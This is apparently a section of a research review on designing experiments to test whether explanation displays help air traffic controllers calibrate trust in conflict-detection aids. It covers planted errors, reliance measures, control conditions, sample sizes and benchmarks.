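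Those false alarms had a few recurring causes, and the controllers already knew about the closed flight records. Researchers who plant errors must decide whether to copy such a pattern. If every false alarm involves a climbing aircraft, participants may learn to distrust warnings about climbs without reading the explanations. This is a realistic kind of calibrated trust, but researchers should credit the explanation only if people who have it learn the pattern faster or more completely than people without it.

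### Whether an explanation exposes an error or makes it persuasive

Controllers can catch a false alarm caused by a wrong rate of climb more easily when the display shows that rate than when it shows only that the aircraft are converging. The vaguer message may make the false alarm persuasive, because the aircraft really are converging.

To separate these effects, a test needs both correct and false warnings, each with and without the explanation. The hypothetical results below show why.

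| Display | Correct warnings accepted | False warnings accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain warning | 80% | 50% | 0.84 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 90% | 30% | 1.81 |
| Explanation that persuades | 90% | 65% | 0.90 |

In a test with a flawless aid the two explanations would tie at 90 per cent. Planting only a few false alarms may not be enough either. If 19 warnings in 20 are correct, participants respond correctly to 87 per cent of warnings with the persuasive explanation and 79 per cent with the plain warning, so it looks like an improvement. If one warning in five is correct, as with the FAA's probe, the figures become 46 and 56 per cent. (In practice people would probably adjust how readily they accept warnings, but perhaps not by enough.)

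Lower acceptance of false warnings doesn't prove that participants understood the mistake. A cluttered or confusing display might make them suspicious, in which case they should also reject more correct warnings. Researchers can test this further by planting some errors that the display reveals and others that it can't, such as an error caused by a planned turn missing from the flight plan. If the explanation works by exposing errors, it should help with the ones it reveals and make little difference to the others. Researchers could also ask participants, after they reject a warning, what they thought was wrong with it.

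Asking participants for an answer before the warning appears gives more direct evidence. A participant who judges a pair of aircraft safe, then switches to "conflict" after reading a false warning and its explanation, has abandoned a correct answer because of the aid. But this method makes everyone assess the pair unaided first, a step that people who trust the aid too much might otherwise skip. A team could collect first answers in only some blocks and compare how often participants accept false warnings in blocks with and without them.

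Showing how sure the software is can help controllers see which warnings are doubtful, but it may not stop false alarms from disrupting their other work. Colcombe tested a similar idea, conflict alerts graded by likelihood, in a dissertation on alerts for pilots. Aids with more false alarms made pilots worse at the other tasks they were doing at the same time, and grading the alerts did not remove this effect. Controllers work differently from pilots, but they also have other tasks, and a warning marked "uncertain" still takes time to check.

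## Measuring trust and appropriate reliance

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they trust the aid, and reliance by recording what people do with its output. Researchers need both measures because an explanation can change one without changing the other.

### Trust questionnaires

One of the most widely used measures of trust is the scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 to 7, some favourable (it is reliable) and some unfavourable (it is deceptive). The statements came from studies of how closely people associate various words with trust and distrust. This is some reason to think the scale covers what people mean by trust, but it doesn't show that a high score is associated with any particular behaviour.

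Hunt (2013), in *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude*, used an eight-item adaptation of the scale in a NASA simulation of traffic near Atlanta. The task was scheduling, not conflict detection. The software advised speeds that would bring aircraft to a point on schedule, and errors in the wind forecast and the assumed aircraft performance made its advice less accurate. One measure of reliance was the difference between the speeds the software advised and those operators issued. Hunt found that trust was distinct from reliance and took this as support for using the scale in air traffic control. This support is weak, because a scale that measured nothing relevant would also fail to match reliance.

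Hunt also reported Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. A high alpha shows that the items have something in common, though that something could be a general liking for the software.

The SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI) is a questionnaire for controllers from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe. It covers overall trust and what trust depends on, such as whether the tool is reliable, predictable and understandable. Zhong, Goh and Woo report in *Heading Toward Trusted ATCO-AI Systems* that SATI is popular and easy to administer, but that critics fault it for omitting personality and past experience. This omission matters little when the same people try every display, because they bring the same personality and history to each.

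The SATI item on understanding is a bigger problem for explanation displays. An explanation that makes the tool seem easier to understand raises that rating directly, even if controllers are no better at telling right warnings from wrong ones. Researchers should therefore report the items separately. SATI is popular and easy to use, but that doesn't show that its scores predict reliance.

Many experiments measure trust with a few questions written for the occasion, or just one, such as "How much do you trust this aid?" A single question is quick enough to repeat during a run, but if a participant misreads it, the score is affected and there are no other items to reveal the error. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had 24 participants rate six statements about trust after a conflict detection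 experiment. They found no significant correlation between the ratings and how much the aid had helped or harmed each person. With this sample size and their strict significance threshold, only a correlation above about 0.55 would have been significant, so a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

Even a well-validated scale doesn't measure whether the level of trust is appropriate. Raising the average rating from 4 to 6 out of 7 is an improvement if participants had trusted a good aid too little, but dangerous if the aid is often wrong. Zhong and colleagues point out that controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment didn't give the conflict detection aid high trust ratings even when it was 100 per cent reliable, so higher ratings would have been better calibrated. In a block with many planted errors, a good explanation should usually lower trust ratings.

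### Responding to alerts and relying on silence

A participant can respond sensibly when an aid raises an alert and still depend on the aid too much when it doesn't. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, follows a common convention in using "compliance" for acting when the aid raises an alert and "reliance" for holding back when it doesn't.

Schuler gives an example with 100 events. The aid raises 56 alerts, 32 of them correctly, and stays silent 44 times, 36 of them correctly. Its alerts are therefore right 57 per cent of the time and its silences 82 per cent, for an overall reliability of 68 per cent. A participant who put 68 per cent trust in every output would match the aid's overall reliability but trust the alerts too much and the silences too little.

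Researchers can record responses to alerts fairly easily, because each alert concerns a particular pair of aircraft and starts at a known time. Reliance on the absence of an alert is harder to measure because there is no starting time. Researchers have to infer it from whether and how late participants find the conflicts the aid misses, and from how often they look at aircraft it hasn't flagged. A study that records only what happens after alerts can't show whether participants have stopped searching for conflicts themselves.

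A participant can follow an aid's output, ignore it, or check it. Schuler's meta-analysis of earlier experiments examined how automation reliability affects these choices. When a larger share of alerts was correct, people more often followed them without checking, and the same was true of silences (regression coefficients of 0.74 for alerts and 0.89 for silences). They also checked less as the aid became more reliable (−0.52 for alerts and −0.90 for silences), though the difference between these two coefficients was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). People evidently adjust to an aid's reliability to some extent through experience, even without an explanation.

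In experiments where participants have to open extra information to check an alert, the computer can log each check. But a controller checks an alert by looking at aircraft already on the radar screen, so researchers would need eye tracking to record these checks.

Operators may skip a check because another task needs their attention, rather than because they trust the automation too much. Schuler's participants looked for threats in images while tracking a moving target, and they accepted some loss of detection accuracy to give the tracking more attention. A controller handling several radio calls may make a similar choice. Comparing displays under the same workload helps to separate this trade-off from overtrust.

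### Agreement, switching and two reliance ratios

When participants answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, researchers can calculate four measures. Two of these are agreement and switching. Agreement is the share of final answers that match the advice. Switching is the share of cases in which the first answer differed from the advice and the participant changed to match it. Neither depends on whether the advice was right, so an explanation that makes people accept any advice would score well on both. Acceptance rates in experiments on resolution advice, such as MAHALO, are also a form of agreement.

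The other two measures separate good switches from bad ones. Researchers call them relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

RSR = right first answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

In a hypothetical test, participants judge 200 pairs of aircraft with each display. Their first answers are right for 150 pairs, and the aid is right for 160. Both are right for 120 pairs and both are wrong for 10, so only the aid is right for 40 pairs and only the participant is right for 30. If participants always keep their first answer when the aid agrees with it, the results might look like this.

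| | Plain warning | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Switched, all disagreements | 48 of 70 (69%) | 55 of 70 (79%) |
| Final answers matching the advice | 178 of 200 (89%) | 185 of 200 (92.5%) |
| Final answers correct | 162 of 200 (81%) | 163 of 200 (81.5%) |

Participants get four more cases right because they accept more good advice, and three more wrong because they accept more bad advice. Accuracy therefore rises by one case, but resistance to bad advice falls by a quarter. Reporting only accuracy and agreement would omit that fall and make the explanation look mildly successful.

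The explanation has mostly made participants readier to switch. Sensitivity can be calculated here by treating a switch to right advice as a hit and a switch to wrong advice as a false alarm. It is z(0.75) − z(0.60) = 0.42 with the plain warning and z(0.85) − z(0.70) = 0.51 with the explanation, so participants have become barely better at telling good advice from bad. (With numbers this small, chance could explain the changes in both ratios.)

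The net gain also depends on how often the advice was right when participants disagreed with it. Both ratios moved by 10 percentage points, so accuracy rose only because more of these disagreements involved right advice than wrong. With 30 cases of right advice and 40 of wrong, the same explanation would have reduced the number of correct answers by one. The type of mistake matters too. If the four gains were false alarms avoided and the three losses were conflicts that participants had spotted and then dismissed, few controllers would want the display. Researchers should therefore calculate each ratio separately for "conflict" and "no conflict" advice.

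Strickland and colleagues note that someone who always follows an aid more accurate than they are will sometimes accept wrong advice, even though following it is the best policy. In the example, always following the aid gives 160 correct answers, compared with 150 for participants on their own. An explanation is meant to help people do better than blind acceptance, but participants gave only 162 correct answers with the plain warning and 163 with the explanation.

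RAIR and RSR both exclude the 10 pairs on which the participant and the aid are both wrong. An explanation that showed a doubtful rate of climb might usefully lead the participant to reconsider the shared mistake, but neither ratio would measure that benefit.

Skilled participants also provide few cases for calculating the ratios. Suppose a controller is right about 95 per cent of pairs unaided, an aid is right about 90 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 pairs, only four or five would combine a wrong first answer with right advice, and nine or ten would combine a right first answer with wrong advice. Researchers would need to test each controller on several hundred pairs or pool results across controllers.

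### Dashboards and chatbots for drone intrusion alerts

An experiment on drone security shows how far people's trust ratings can differ from their resistance to bad advice. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, had 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning audit 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software's verdict was right for 14 alerts and wrong for six. The researchers made sure that its stated confidence did not indicate whether a verdict was right.

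A third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third had a dashboard with charts showing which inputs had affected the verdict, what would have changed it, and what happened if they altered an input. The rest asked questions of a chatbot, which ran the same explanation methods and described the results in ordinary language.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
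| Switching | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Average trust on the questionnaire was nearly the same for the two explanation displays, at 4.23 with the chatbot and 4.20 with the dashboard, but average resistance to wrong verdicts was less than half as high with the chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot's explanations as slightly more useful overall, at 4.10 against 3.90. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the verdicts easier to accept and left people less inclined to inspect the evidence.

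Both displays improved accuracy over the verdict alone. But a participant who accepted all 20 verdicts without reading anything would have scored 0.70, about the same as the chatbot group and only slightly below the dashboard group.

The reliance figures call for caution. Taken at face value, they mean that the chatbot group gave up 89 per cent of their right answers when the verdict was wrong but only 48 per cent of their wrong answers when it was right. It would be strange for wrong verdicts to persuade people so much more often than right ones. The wrong verdicts were deliberately made to sound confident, which may be part of the reason. The scoring may also have contributed, because each person saw only six wrong verdicts and some may have got none of those cases right at first. Counting those people as 0 would lower the average RSR, and Nguyen and colleagues don't say how they handled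 this.

Some of the test statistics also look too large for 57 people. A rough calculation from the reported averages and standard deviations gives about 10 for RSR, where the paper reports 38.26, and about 1 for RAIR, where it reports 11.01. With three groups, the statistic must be at least about 6 to be significant. The paper's test uses ranks, so this check is only approximate, but it supports an effect of explanations on RSR and casts doubt on the effect on RAIR. The tests compare all three groups at once, so they don't show which groups differ. The gap in RSR between the chatbot and the dashboard is about 1.5 standard errors, which could be chance.

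The participants were auditing past incidents. A controller managing live traffic would have less time to question a chatbot, and probably less time to inspect a dashboard.

### Asking for an answer before the advice

Both reliance ratios require controllers to judge a pair of aircraft before seeing the warning, which changes their job. In service, the warning may be the reason a controller looks at the pair at all. Giving a judgement first may also make controllers defend it, so the experiment could underestimate how readily they would accept the same warning at work.

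The method hardly works for measuring reliance on the absence of an alert in a full sector, because the test is meant to show whether participants would have looked at the aircraft pair unprompted.

Moving traffic causes a further problem because the aircraft are closer together by the time participants give their second answer. The conflict is then easier to judge, so some people would change their minds without any advice. A team can freeze the traffic between the two answers. Alternatively, it can measure how much switching comes from a second look by including trials in which participants answer twice without seeing advice.

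Researchers can instead compare answers on matched pairs of aircraft, some judged with advice and some without. In the experiment by Strickland and colleagues, 24 students and members of the public each made 2,400 decisions over two days, half unaided and half with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. The researchers reused the speeds and distances of each pair and disguised the repeats with new callsigns, rotated tracks and, for most pairs, a different order. All the aircraft flew at the same altitude and crossed at right angles.

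On the matched pairs, participants were 89 per cent accurate without advice, 94 per cent with correct advice and 73 per cent with wrong advice. Their overall accuracy with the aid was about 92 per cent, slightly better than that of the participants or the aid alone. Wrong advice also slowed people who still answered correctly, from 2.02 seconds to 2.48.

These averages give rough equivalents of the two ratios. If right advice never misled anyone and wrong advice never corrected anyone, participants switched to the right answer in 5 of the 11 cases per 100 that they would have got wrong (45 per cent) and kept 73 of the 89 answers that they would have got right (82 per cent). The method doesn't alter the task, but it can't show which individual answers changed, and it needs many trials. Even with 2,400 decisions, each participant saw only 120 cases of wrong advice.

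The participants whose accuracy improved most with correct advice also tended to lose the most accuracy with wrong advice (correlation 0.79). Some participants apparently gave the aid more weight than others did, whether or not it was right. In an experiment without planted errors, those who gave it more weight would have looked like its best users.

How people used the advice also depended on what mistakes cost them. Participants lost nine times as much of their bonus for accepting wrong advice as for rejecting right advice. They didn't know the exact weights, but were told in the instructions that accepting wrong advice would cost them substantially more. People might well resist wrong advice less in a study with no such penalty, so RSR figures from experiments with different rewards are hard to compare.

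Response times can give some indication of how people combine the advice with what they see. Strickland and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict" build up separately, and the first to reach its threshold determines the response. Advice mainly slowed the build-up of evidence for the answer it opposed and did little to speed up the build-up for the answer it recommended. Participants therefore still needed evidence from the traffic before they could answer.

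That changed with a more reliable aid. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, compared aids that were right 75 and 95 per cent of the time, again in conflict detection. With the 75 per cent aid, participants mainly used the advice to inform their own judgement. With the 95 per cent aid, they counted the advice directly as evidence for an answer. Participants who used the advice this way also tended to report more trust. Their questionnaire answers therefore did correspond to a difference in how they made decisions, although the researchers inferred that difference from a model and could not observe it directly.

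### Perceived and actual reliability

To check whether trust is calibrated, researchers need to compare it with the aid's reliability, but a rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared with a reliability of 85 per cent. They can instead ask participants what percentage of the aid's answers they think are right. If participants say 95 per cent and the true figure is 85, they overestimate the aid's reliability by 10 percentage points. Alerts and silences can differ greatly in accuracy, so it makes sense to ask about each separately.

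An accurate overall estimate can still be useless for individual cases. Suppose an aid gives 20 warnings and 16 are right. One participant rates the chance that each warning is right at 80 per cent. Another gives 90 per cent to the 16 right ones and 40 per cent to the four wrong ones. Both average 80 per cent, but only the second can tell which warnings to doubt. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between the rating and the outcome, with a right warning counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

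Brier score = average of (rating − outcome)²

The first participant scores 0.16 and the second 0.04, where lower is better. An explanation display should lower this score if it exposes the aid's errors.

Some researchers use a less demanding test. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, consider it practically impossible to verify that trust matches trustworthiness exactly, so their online study of 196 people tested whether participants trusted better image classifiers more than worse ones. Participants in the 2022 conflict detection experiment passed this kind of test, because they trusted the 75 per cent aid less than the 95 per cent one. But people could pass it and still trust both aids too much, for example by estimating their reliability at 95 and 99 per cent.

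People also take time to estimate how reliable an aid is. Schuler describes experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which participants classified vessels in a maritime simulation and then accepted or rejected an aid's recommendation. In some conditions the aid's reliability switched between 55 and 95 per cent. Participants who started with the aid at low reliability increased their use only gradually after it improved, while those who started with it at high reliability cut back more sharply after it got worse. In a later study with aids that were 60 or 90 per cent reliable, participants used the aid too little at first and were slow to adjust.

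A trust rating taken after a short session may therefore mostly reflect how much participants have learned about the aid so far. Repeated estimates would show whether an explanation speeds up that learning or improves its final result. In Schuler's work, people who were told how likely the aid was to be right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who weren't.

Teaching people about their own calibration may not be enough to improve how they use automated advice. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found that feedback on trust calibration did not make participants more accurate in using an automated aid, but greater transparency did. Transparency also raised trust and lowered perceived workload. The higher trust is encouraging because participants also became better at using the advice.

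Trust should also change from case to case as the software becomes more or less certain. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of situation in another control task, in which people diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with help from an AI agent called Daphne. In one session Daphne described in qualitative terms how likely each diagnosis was, and in the other it gave numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. Each session mixed fairly certain diagnoses with very uncertain ones.

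Every measure, including task performance, trust and reliance, was significantly lower under high uncertainty. Worse diagnoses are a problem, but calibrated trust should fall when a diagnosis is doubtful. The fuller explanations improved performance especially when uncertainty was high, so a test with only clear-cut cases would probably have understated their value. However, they added both numbers and reasons, so the comparison can't show which helped. A team testing a conflict detection aid could separate the two by showing the probability of a conflict with and without the assumed rate of climb it is based on.

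## Designing a fair comparison of displays

Suppose participants judge 84 per cent of aircraft pairs correctly with a plain warning and 89 per cent when an explanation appears beside it. The reasons in the explanation may have helped them, or any extra panel with useful facts about the traffic might have helped as much. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to choose the right displays to compare and recruit enough participants to detect a difference.

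### Control conditions

A full test has four conditions. The results in this table are hypothetical.

| Condition | What participants see | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No aid | The radar picture | 78% |
| 2. Plain warning | The aid marks the two aircraft | 84% |
| 3. Equal detail | The warning, plus the pair's present distance and closing speed from the radar | 88% |
| 4. Explanation | The warning, plus the rate of climb and ground speed that the software assumed | 89% |

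Of the 11-percentage-point gain between the first and last conditions, 6 points come from the warning, 4 from having relevant figures next to it, and at most 1 from seeing the software's assumptions. A team that tested only those two conditions might credit the whole gain to the explanation.

The equal-detail panel should match the explanation in size, position and reading time. Depending on what it wants to rule out, the team can fill the panel with traffic figures, to test whether the explanation is better than other useful information, or with an empty ("placebic") explanation such as "these aircraft need attention", to test whether having something to read is enough. The aid's stated confidence is also a good comparison because it takes up almost no space. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes research in which explanations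 did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing the model's confidence.

A chess experiment shows why the choice of control matters. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had online workers practise puzzles with a program that recommended moves. One group saw no explanations, another saw placebic ones ("This move is the most advantageous") and a third saw informative ones ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). The workers then attempted puzzles without help, with higher scores for being faster and using fewer moves. The average scores were 0.110 for the group with no explanations, 0.102 for the placebic group and 0.129 for the informative group. The informative group did significantly better than the placebic group but not significantly better than the group with no explanations. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly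 between the three groups.

The comparison had flaws that a display experiment could easily repeat. The screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, which interrupted only the two groups with explanations. The researchers also removed unfinished, very slow and error-filled attempts, which left 70 of the 97 people who had tried the test puzzles.

Placebic controls are rare, according to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), although *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends a baseline without explanations and, for comparative studies, a second baseline with, for example, random explanations. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a placebic control with two language models in place of human readers. Written explanations of electricity forecasts made the models more confident but no more accurate, and the placebic control indicated that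 the extra confidence came from the presence of text, whatever its content. People may react differently, but the same control would work in a study of air traffic controllers.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments on resolution advice, MAHALO and ARTIMATION, each with three displays. All six displays included advice, so comparing them can show whether more explanation helps, but not whether controllers would do better without advice.

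### Order, practice and repeated scenarios

If each participant uses every display, researchers can compare each person's scores across displays, so differences in general skill cancel out. But people improve with practice and then tire, so the order of the displays affects the results.

Counterbalancing spreads these effects evenly. With the four conditions numbered as in the table, a quarter of the participants could follow each of the orders 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2. Each condition then appears once in every position and immediately follows each of the others once. The number of participants should be a multiple of four.

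Counterbalancing the order of displays fails when using one display changes how people use the next. Suppose participants catch 80 per cent of the aid's errors with the explanation, whether they use it first or second, and 70 per cent with the plain warning if they use that first. Those who start with the explanation learn that the aid misjudges climbs, and then catch 78 per cent with the plain warning. The plain warning's average over both orders is 74 per cent, so the explanation appears to add 6 percentage points instead of 10. Researchers can check for this by reporting the results for each participant's first display separately, but that comparison is between different people and needs far more participants.

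Orders also have to be balanced within each type of participant. The small drone-flying study *The eyes and hearts of UAV pilots* (2022) counterbalanced its tasks without taking expertise into account. Three of the four novices flew one task later in the session than most of the four experts. It was the only task on which the experts didn't outperform the novices, and the novices' extra practice may be the reason.

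Controllers have years of practice with ordinary radar displays and none with the explanation display. If they get five minutes to learn it, the test partly measures unfamiliarity. It is fairer to let everyone practise with each display until they can answer, say, nine out of ten questions about it correctly, and to record how long that took.

Repeating the same traffic with each display removes differences in difficulty, but participants may recognise it even if it is rotated and given new callsigns. Someone who remembers that the climbing aircraft levelled off last time no longer needs the explanation to reject a false alarm. Researchers can add near-copies in which a small change of speed removes the conflict, so that relying on the remembered answer leads to a mistake. They can also write four sets of scenarios and vary which set goes with each display, so that no participant sees the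 same traffic twice and each set appears equally often with each display. Using different sets adds some noise, because they will never be equally hard.

### Controllers, trainees and students

Students are useful for questions about perception, such as whether people can read a display and how it affects thousands of quick judgements. Trainees near the end of their course also know the separation rules and basic working methods, but they haven't yet formed habits in a particular sector. Only experienced controllers can show whether a display fits the way they already scan traffic, plan and divide their attention.

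Software engineering researchers have also argued for years about whether students can stand in for professionals in experiments. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) points out that novices tend to rely on superficial cues and make mistakes in complex situations. It also gives a reason to use students, which is that a comparison of two methods could have the same result with them as with professionals, even if the professionals are faster.

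That case is weaker for explanations, because their value depends on what the reader knows. If a display shows that the software predicts a heavy airliner near its cruising level will climb at 3,000 feet a minute, a controller would probably find that implausible. A student might accept it, so a student experiment would underrate the display. But if the controller had already noticed the slow climb on the radar label, the explanation would help only the student. A sensible plan is to use students to discard poor versions and to test only the best one or two with controllers.

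When a study tests both controllers and students, it should report their results separately. ARTIMATION tested both, and Cocchioni and colleagues report that the experts were generally less optimistic than the students that the visual explanations would improve performance.

Controllers are hard to recruit for studies because control rooms need them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies controllers' ability to monitor traffic as the main limit on airspace capacity. In *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) lists staff shortages among the pressures pushing European air traffic control to its limits. Recruiting the general public is far easier. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an online study of explanations, recruited 320 people at $6.10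 each, less than $2,000 in total. Most of them knew little about AI or the study's task, which involved credit limit applications.

### How many participants

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will give a significant result if an effect of a certain size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive when there is no effect. For two displays that everyone uses, the size of the effect is

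d = average difference between the displays / standard deviation of participants' differences

and the number of participants needed is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 / d² + 2

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the bell-curve values for the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. The table gives the smallest effect that each sample size can detect with 80 per cent power. The last column assumes that the time an explanation saves in finding conflicts varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 seconds.

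| Participants | Smallest detectable d | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.89 | 18 s |
| 21 | 0.64 | 13 s |
| 32 | 0.51 | 10 s |
| 128 | 0.25 | 5 s |

Giving each person only one display would require many more people. If participants' scores with the two displays have a correlation of 0.7, detecting a gain of half a standard deviation takes 21 people who use both displays, or 128 people split into two groups, one for each display.

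Splitting a small sample by expertise also makes effects harder to detect. A test on ARTIMATION's 11 controllers alone could detect an effect of about 0.94 standard deviations. Showing that the explanation helped 10 students more than 11 controllers would require a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations between their average gains.

More trials per person can partly make up for a shortage of controllers, because they reduce the error in each person's measured time saving but not the real variation between people. Suppose the true time saved varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and each person's detection times vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. With six conflicts per display, the standard deviation of the measured differences is √(100 + 2 × 900/6), or 20 seconds. With twelve, it falls to 15.8 seconds, and a study with 12 participants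 can detect a saving of 14 seconds instead of 18.

Few explanation studies report such calculations. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88 per cent gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 88 per cent reported no power analysis. Small samples are also normal in other fields. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants for user studies at leading venues such as CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. An experiment with 32 controllers is fairly large by these standards but still likely to miss a saving of five seconds.

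### Missed effects and chance findings

Suppose an explanation saves eight seconds on average and a team tests it on 12 controllers, with the same 20-second standard deviation. The experiment has only about a 24 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. If the measured saving is exactly eight seconds, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 5 seconds to a saving of 21, so the display might do slight harm or a lot of good. Any significant saving found in an experiment this small would also overstate the true one, because the measured saving must be nearly 13 seconds to be significant.

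Lukassen and colleagues found in their first experiment that the language models were right 41.7 per cent of the time with structured information alone and 39.2 per cent with a written explanation added. They conclude that the explanation added nothing, but their 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.47 to 1.48, so the explanation could have roughly halved the odds of a correct answer or raised them by almost half.

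To claim that an explanation makes no practical difference, researchers must decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, then show that the plausible values all fall within that range. Lukassen and colleagues set a range of odds ratios from 0.84 to 1.20 and required 95 per cent of the probability to lie within it. When they compared the fullest version, which included the explanation, with the bare forecast, only 35 per cent of the probability lay within the range. In the conflict detection example, a study would need nearly 140 participants to have 80 per cent power to show that a display changes detection time by less than five seconds either way, even if the display's true effect were zero.

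The opposite mistake comes from measuring many things. A team that compares three displays in pairs on 10 measures carries out 30 tests. If the displays are all equally good and the tests are independent, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one difference will look significant at the 5 per cent level. In practice the chance is somewhat lower, because some measures, such as response time and time left, are related.

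The simplest protection against false positives is to name one main measure and one main comparison in a public plan before collecting data. Teams with several main measures can use a stricter significance threshold. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) lowered its threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125 because it tested several hypotheses, and calculated that its four groups needed 244 people in total. At 0.05, about 180 would have been enough.

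Holm's method, which Lukassen and colleagues used, is less strict than a flat threshold. With four measures, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. P-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20 would give two significant results, while a flat threshold of 0.0125 would give one.

### From an experiment to a benchmark

If one laboratory finds that a heatmap saves 10 seconds and another finds that a text explanation saves 15, the text isn't necessarily better. The second laboratory may have used easier traffic or a worse plain warning. A benchmark makes such results comparable by having every team use the same materials:

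- **Scenarios.** Teams need the exact traffic, including wind and the timing of radio calls. Some scenarios should stay hidden until the final test, so that designers can't tune a display to them.
- **Baseline.** The plain warning has to appear at the same moment and look the same in every laboratory.
- **Error schedule.** This lists the pairs that the aid gets wrong and the false input behind each mistake, such as a wrong rate of climb.
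- **Measures.** Teams have to agree on which safe pairs count towards the false-alarm rate and when timing starts.
- **Logs.** A record of what each participant saw and did lets others recalculate the results with a different measure.

No such set appears to exist for testing explanation displays on controllers. SafeTeam, a project on digital assistants in aviation, warns that without usable evaluation frameworks, designers and regulators may struggle to ensure that assistants support their users.

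The AI4REALNET project, which covers power grids, railways and air traffic control, comes close in ambition. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that the project's evaluation framework has 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios, and protocols for assessing workload and trust. The project has also added scenarios to the BlueSky simulator, and its *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two validation campaigns to produce the results. These common measures would be useful in a benchmark, but the public summaries mention neither a shared set of conflicts for controllers to detect nor a schedule of planted errors. The air traffic work that CORDIS describes includes dividing airspace into sectors, which is a different task from detecting conflicts.

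NATS's training exercises are the closest thing to a shared set of scenarios. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes them as a regulator-certified benchmark for software agents, with automatic scoring and an interface that lets controllers inspect an agent's plans and take over individual aircraft. Kent and colleagues say the assessment covers safety, planning, coordination and interpretability, where interpretability means that the agent's instructions follow standard phraseology and make logical sense. An agent could score well on interpretability even if its display led controllers to accept a false warning, so a benchmark for displays would also need the planted errors and the reliance measures.

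## Experiments on displays for finding conflicts

Experiments at Linköping University in Sweden come closest to testing whether a display helps people find conflicts sooner. With every display, the software had already detected the conflicts. The results therefore show how quickly people notice and understand conflicts that the software has found, but provide little evidence about whether people can spot one in unmarked traffic.

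### Altitude on a clock face

In *Design and Evaluation Study of Visual Analytics Decision Support Tools*, Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues (2022) tested two displays that show altitude graphically, which a radar screen gives only as numbers. In one illustration, an aircraft descending from 38,000 feet and another climbing from 17,000 lose separation at 24,000 feet after six minutes. With an ordinary radar screen, the controller has to work out that point from each aircraft's altitude and rate of climb or descent.

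The first display, ATL-Viz, looks like a clock. Each aircraft in conflict appears as a small symbol. Its angle shows the time left until the pair loses separation, which happens at 3 o'clock, and its distance from the centre shows altitude. The second display, RAD-Viz, swaps these, so angle shows altitude and aircraft move outwards as time runs out. On both displays, pointing at a symbol enlarges it and shows which headings and rates of climb lead to a conflict. A patterned stretch marks headings that would solve the current conflict but cause another.

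The displays show only traffic information, not how the software reached its prediction or how sure it is. The simulated aircraft flew at constant speed without wind, so there was hardly any uncertainty to show, and the experiment had no planted errors.

The standard display used for comparison paired the radar screen with a graph that plots each detected conflict by the time left and how close the aircraft will come to each other. The radar screen stayed on in every condition, so the new displays added a picture of altitude, a set of possible manoeuvres, a different layout of time and a way to give instructions directly from the graph. Any of these additions could explain an improvement in performance.

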